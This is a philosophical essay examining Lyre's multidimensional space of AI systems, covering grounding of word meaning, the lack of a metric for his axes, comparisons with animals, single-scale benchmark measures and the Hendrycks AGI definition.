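The 2024 paper also changes Lyre's account of functional grounding. In 2020 he wrote that a typical system like Deep Blue has functional roles "at best", and allowed that Deep Blue captures those of the chess pieces. In 2024 he contrasts it with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. He attributes MuZero's functional grounding to a model of chess that it developed through self-learning. If functional grounding requires self-learning, a system can't score high on functional grounding and zero on self-learning, so these two of his ten dimensions are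 less independent than they seemed.

The earlier view fits Lyre's example better. The rules of chess give the knight its role regardless of how a player learned them. If engineers copied MuZero's trained network onto a new computer, the copy would have learned nothing for itself, but its internal states would play the same roles as the original's. Lyre could reply that the copy inherits MuZero's history, but then functional grounding would depend on more than functional roles.

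Lyre also uses Block's distinction between "short-arm" and "long-arm" roles to bring functional and social grounding closer together. Short-arm roles stop at the boundary of the system, while long-arm roles extend into the world and include social behavior. A word's short-arm role might be to prompt certain inferences, and its long-arm role might include getting someone to pass the salt. In 2024 Lyre calls social grounding a natural extension of functional grounding. He had already said at the end of the 2020 article that the two might merge into one dimension.

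### Can text alone give words meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, as Lyre summarizes it, two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say, perhaps well enough to impersonate one of them. But it knows nothing of life on land, and Bender and Koller hold that it will never understand the words.

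Lyre answers that meaning includes more than reference, and that large amounts of text mirror the world. He also puts the burden of proof on the skeptics, who should explain how a system can behave so meaningfully if its states mean nothing. This last point isn't very persuasive, because the octopus predicts accurately by stipulation and the question is whether accurate prediction is enough. His point about texts is stronger. People regularly refer to things they know only through others, such as Aristotle, and the octopus is also at the end of a causal chain through the two speakers. But someone who talks about Aristotle has met other people and knows from experience what a person is. Bender and Koller can say that borrowed reference works only for a speaker who already has some words with direct grounding.

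Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue instead in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that an internal state refers to something in the world if it has the right causal relations to that thing and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying information about it. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but their function is to pump because that is what they were selected for. Training can similarly select a network's internal states by preserving those that help it succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière are closer to Lyre than to Bender and Koller, since they think some language models can meet these conditions. But they hold that sensors and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Giving Papageno eyes and limbs would therefore not be enough, nor would world models unless training had selected them for tracking the world.

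Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), look inside the models for evidence of three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has an internal feature that unites the different ways one thing can appear. At the middle level, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it replaces many memorized facts with a compact procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz find evidence for all three, but also find that models, unlike people, often run several quite different mechanisms side by side. This mixture could explain how a system like KataGo can show excellent judgment and still make a basic error.

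Lyre considers assessing grounding by looking inside the models, but he is wary of this because the networks are so opaque, and he prefers to apply philosophical theories of meaning. Yet his strongest argument relies on studies of internal representations. He needs both, because only examining a model can show whether it has what the theories require for grounding.

To test the condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose, researchers could look for an internal state that matches some feature of the world and change it to show that the model uses it. They would then examine cases where texts commonly repeat a falsehood. If the state matches the texts, training probably selected it for predicting words. If it matches the facts, and does so more reliably after training that rewards true answers, that would favor the view that its function is to track the world. Such a result would also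 strengthen Lyre's case for world models. It wouldn't refute Bender and Koller, because they can grant the octopus in their thought experiment any internal structure and still deny that it understands. They disagree with Lyre about whether a speaker can borrow the meaning of every word from other people, which no experiment on a language model can settle.

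## Comparing machines, animals and people, and what "human-level" means

In his first sketch of the space, which has only three axes, Lyre puts Deep Blue close to the origin, where every value is zero. AlphaGo is much higher on self-learning. AlphaGo Zero is further along the generalization axis than AlphaGo, and AlphaZero is further still. None of these programs has any grounding beyond functional roles. Google Duplex, the telephone assistant, is slightly further along the grounding axis.

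These placements are rough judgments, and some fit poorly with the rest of the article. For example, the article places AlphaGo Zero higher than AlphaGo on generalization but level with it on self-learning. AlphaGo Zero should be higher on self-learning too, because it taught itself from the start, whereas AlphaGo began with human games.

The grounding axis is ambiguous as well. In the three-axis sketch, it measures how firmly a system's meanings are anchored in the world, so AlphaGo scores zero. In the full space, functional role grounding is one of three kinds of grounding, and AlphaGo has a good deal of it. Lyre gives no rule for combining the three kinds into a single score, or for combining the six self-x-capacities. The choice of rule can change how a system ranks against a person. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 3 for self-learning and 0 for the other five capacities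 would rank below a person who scores 1 on all six if the rule used the average (0.5) or the lowest score (0), but above that person if it used the highest (3).

### Using people to calibrate the axes

Lyre would like to give the space a metric, a rule that defines the distance between any two points. Without one, nobody can say whether AlphaGo is closer to Deep Blue or to a person. He treats human-level AI as a point in the space rather than a level on a single scale, and proposes it as a reference because it has a value on every axis and can help calibrate them all.

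Lyre sketches superhuman AI as the region around a straight line that runs from the origin through the human point and beyond. A system exactly on this line has human proportions, so if it has twice the human value for generalization, it also has twice the human value for grounding and self-x-capacity. Lyre also includes systems within a suitable angle of the line, but he doesn't specify the angle.

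Calibration requires deciding which people to use. Lyre notes that healthy adults exceed newborns and patients with dementia in semantic skills, so real people are spread over a region of the state space. Self-replication is also a problem, because people can't copy themselves unaided. Their value is therefore zero, which can't serve as a unit.

Lyre's axes have a zero and a human mark but no rule for spacing the values, so even agreeing on a human value for every axis wouldn't be enough to turn them into measuring scales. A thermometer likewise needs a rule for spacing the degrees, in addition to marks for the freezing and boiling points of water.

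An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. The three values are for self-x-capacity, grounding and generalization, in that order, and the human point is (1, 1, 1). For a system at (x, y, z), the angle θ from the human line follows from

cos θ = (x + y + z) / (√3 · √(x² + y² + z²))

| System | Values | Angle from the human line | Angle after taking square roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
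| A | (2, 2, 1.8) | about 3° | about 1° |
| B | (3, 0.2, 3) | about 33° | about 25° |
| C | (1.1, 1.1, 20) | about 50° | about 36° |

Suppose the limit is 30°. With the original values, A counts as superhuman and B doesn't. Now suppose a second researcher records the square root of every value. The rankings on each axis stay the same, and the human point stays at (1, 1, 1) because the square root of 1 is 1. But B is now only about 25° from the line, so it counts as superhuman even though its abilities haven't changed. Lyre's article gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers over the other.

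System C scores above people on every axis, but it falls outside the limit both times because its generalization is so far ahead of its scores on the other axes. System B can fall within the limit even with grounding well below the human level. An angle therefore picks out systems with a humanlike balance of abilities, which aren't always the systems that surpass people.

Without a metric, the only safe comparison is that one system is higher than another on every axis, because stretching the axes can't reverse that. By this test, A and C surpass the human point, while B is neither above nor below it. Many pairs, probably including a raven and a language model, have no overall order under this test. Comparing systems on all ten axes is also safer than comparing them on three, since the three depend on how someone combines the ten.

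Lyre left the metric to later research, and work citing the article doesn't seem to have supplied one. *AIGenC* (Cătărău-Cotutiu, Mondragón and Alonso, 2023), a proposal for more creative learning systems, cites him only in passing, on how well deep learning extracts patterns from its training data. Lyre's own 2024 paper uses words such as "weak" and "indirect", rather than numbers, to grade the grounding of language models.

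### General AI and human-level AI

Lyre objects to equating AGI with human-level AI because generalization has no upper limit. Systems can keep becoming more general after they surpass people, so the human level is just one value on that scale.

This argument isn't decisive, because one can accept an endless axis and still define AGI as reaching the human value on it, just as the law can set an age of adulthood although people keep getting older. Lyre's space gives a better reason to distinguish human-level AI from general AI, since human-level AI needs the human value on every axis, whereas general AI needs a high value on only one. A system that mastered a wider range of problems than any person, but whose words had much weaker grounding, would be general AI without being human-level AI.

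People haven't generally adopted Lyre's usage. In early 2026, when some people were saying that GPT-5.3 was already AGI, Todd disagreed in *Do we already have AGI?*. AI at that time was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others, and he called it "impressively general, but not yet AGI". The remark makes sense only if "general" means covering a wide range of tasks and "AGI" means covering something close to the human range. On a continuous axis, the second term is unnecessary because one can say how general a system is.

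### Animals and other spaces of minds

Lyre ranks the semantic skills of ants, ravens, apes and humans, from lowest to highest, to show that grounding comes in degrees. He cites no studies for this order, which resembles the old "ladder of nature" that placed humans above other animals.

Lyre can rank things on one axis and still reject a single scale of intelligence, which would hold only if the order were the same on every axis. But he gives no example of animals whose order changes from one axis to another, and he also puts people above other animals on self-learning. His extra dimensions separate machines from one another and from living things, but as far as he describes it, animals could still be ranked on a single scale.

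The ranking also hides differences between kinds of grounding. An ant following a scent trail is in direct causal contact with the food it leads to. A language model has at most indirect contact with food, through human writers, but its internal states have far richer functional roles than the ant's. Which of them is more grounded depends on the kind of grounding one means. Self-learning may need to be divided in the same way. *Learning under constraints*, a comparison of biological and artificial learning, treats four things as largely independent: how a system uses resources, how well it can reorganize itself, how it chooses what to attend to and how it uses feedback.

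The idea of mapping minds in this way predates Lyre. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, describes this space as covering evolved minds on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Shanahan expects features that occur together in humans to occur separately in other minds. For example, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. A single score can't represent such a combination, which is the main reason to use several axes.

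Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017), in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, had already placed animals and machines in a space with three axes: autonomous complexity (how a system keeps itself going), cognitive complexity (how it processes information) and social complexity (how it interacts with others). They started from wakefulness and awareness, two scales that doctors use for patients with disorders of consciousness, and looked for equivalents in machines. In their view, AlphaGo has intelligence in one domain but nothing like the drives that keep an organism alive. A bacterium would presumably rank above AlphaGo on autonomy and far below it on cognition. Lyre's animal examples don't include this sort of reversal.

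They do discuss possible measures, such as integrated information, which is roughly the information a network generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. But they concede that comparing the values of living and artificial systems isn't straightforward, and settle for relative positions. So this space doesn't provide the metric Lyre needs either.

*Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) cites Sloman but not Lyre. Rosenbloom builds his space from three nested levels. The lowest is choosing good actions in the present, the next adds learning over a lifetime, and the highest adds abilities such as language, self-awareness and collaboration. Real systems can approximate each level to different degrees. This combines ranked levels with a space, but Rosenbloom takes the abilities at the highest level from human intelligence and admits that the list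 is somewhat ad hoc.

### One scale for language models

Defenders of a single scale now have better evidence than they had in 2020. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They fitted them all with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the formula depends only on differences, adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so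 the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

This method estimates how far apart systems are as well as how they rank, because the assumed curve determines how much capability a given rise in scores represents. The formula fits fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the authors work, keeps a rescaled version up to date. GPT-5 scored 150 on that version in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June 2026.

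Ho and colleagues chose to use one number for simplicity, but they don't believe it captures a model's abilities. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

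Other researchers have applied to AI models the statistical methods that psychologists use on intelligence tests, which look for a few factors that explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for one factor, but finds up to three factors that are stronger than random data would produce. So one factor dominates, and the number of smaller ones depends on the data and the method.

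In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined why the scores rise together. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the strongest component explained 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% typically for people. One reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything, just as primary school children with bigger feet also know more words because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, so release dates explain only part of the pattern. But the models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies tune them to well-known benchmarks, so they are much less independent of one another than people taking a test.

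These correlations were measured in a group of similar systems, so they don't show that all minds vary along one dimension. If Deep Blue, a protein-folding program and an ant were tested on chess, protein-shape prediction and foraging, each would do well on one test and fail the others. Krakauer also mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, but this means only that mice that are good at one task tend to be good at others. It doesn't place mice and people on the same scale. He prefers to speak of the "Dimension of Intelligence", so that different animals and machines can occupy different parts of a larger space.

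Benchmarks also provide little information about most of Lyre's axes. A mathematics score doesn't show whether a model can repair itself or what connects its words to the world. Lyre could accept a single scale for how well language models generalize and still keep his other dimensions. But a score on that scale is more useful than his space to someone choosing between two chatbots, because it predicts how the chatbots will do on tests they haven't taken.

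### Ten abilities and their sum

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives both a profile of abilities and a single score. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The ten abilities it scores come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

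| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, but its total of 57% shows neither. A model that could store no new memories could still reach 90%. However, because each ability is capped at 10 points, a model cannot make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at another, as it could with a plain average of uncapped scores.

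Lyre also has ten dimensions, but they have little in common with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat memory, perception and speed as basic. Lyre regards these as means to something more general. Their scale stops at the human level, while his axes continue past it. Their total score also doesn't measure what he calls generalization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score's breadth comes from covering many domains and doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

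The scores are now old, since GPT-5 is far from the newest model. Yet *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the figures that Hendrycks and colleagues tabulated, which suggests there is no standard update.

### Regions that may be empty

Lyre thinks the empty parts of his space could be as interesting as the occupied ones, because some may be out of reach for any AI. For example, he suggests that high generalization may be impossible without some self-learning or grounding. Biologists reason similarly about the shapes of shells. *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, which maps brains and machines in a different space, explains that gaps can be evidence of constraints on what can evolve. In AI, though, a gap may also mean that nobody has tried to build such a system.

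Block's look-up machine, extended to a robot, would be a counterexample to Lyre's conjecture if it could exist, because it would handle an enormous range of situations without learning anything and, according to Lyre, without any grounding. So the conjecture has to be about what anyone could build with limited time and materials, rather than about what is logically possible.

The evidence so far fits the conjecture if self-learning refers to how a system acquired its abilities. Programs built from hand-written rules stayed narrow, and the broad systems of 2026 are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Lyre counts this kind of training as self-learning.

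The result is less clear if self-learning means the ability to keep learning. Rosenbloom regards training that ends before a system goes into use as only an approximation of lifelong learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories but was still far more general than AlphaZero, which suggests that a system can be quite general with little present ability to learn. But a model can keep notes in files and consult them later. Krakauer argues that a model with such tools is a different cognitive system from the same model without them, and the two would then be different points in Lyre's space. The model with notes may count as a self-learner even though its network stays fixed.

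Experiments can partly settle how general a fixed network can be. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models from spring 2026 went wrong in unfamiliar games, which require a player to explore, plan and adapt. Running such games with and without stored notes would show how much a model's success depends on learning as it plays.

Grounding is harder to test. Lyre credits language models with indirect causal grounding, so he doesn't consider them an exception to the conjecture. But if Bender and Koller are right that a system can't get meaning from text alone, a model trained only on text has no grounding, and its wide range of abilities is evidence against the idea that generalization needs grounding.
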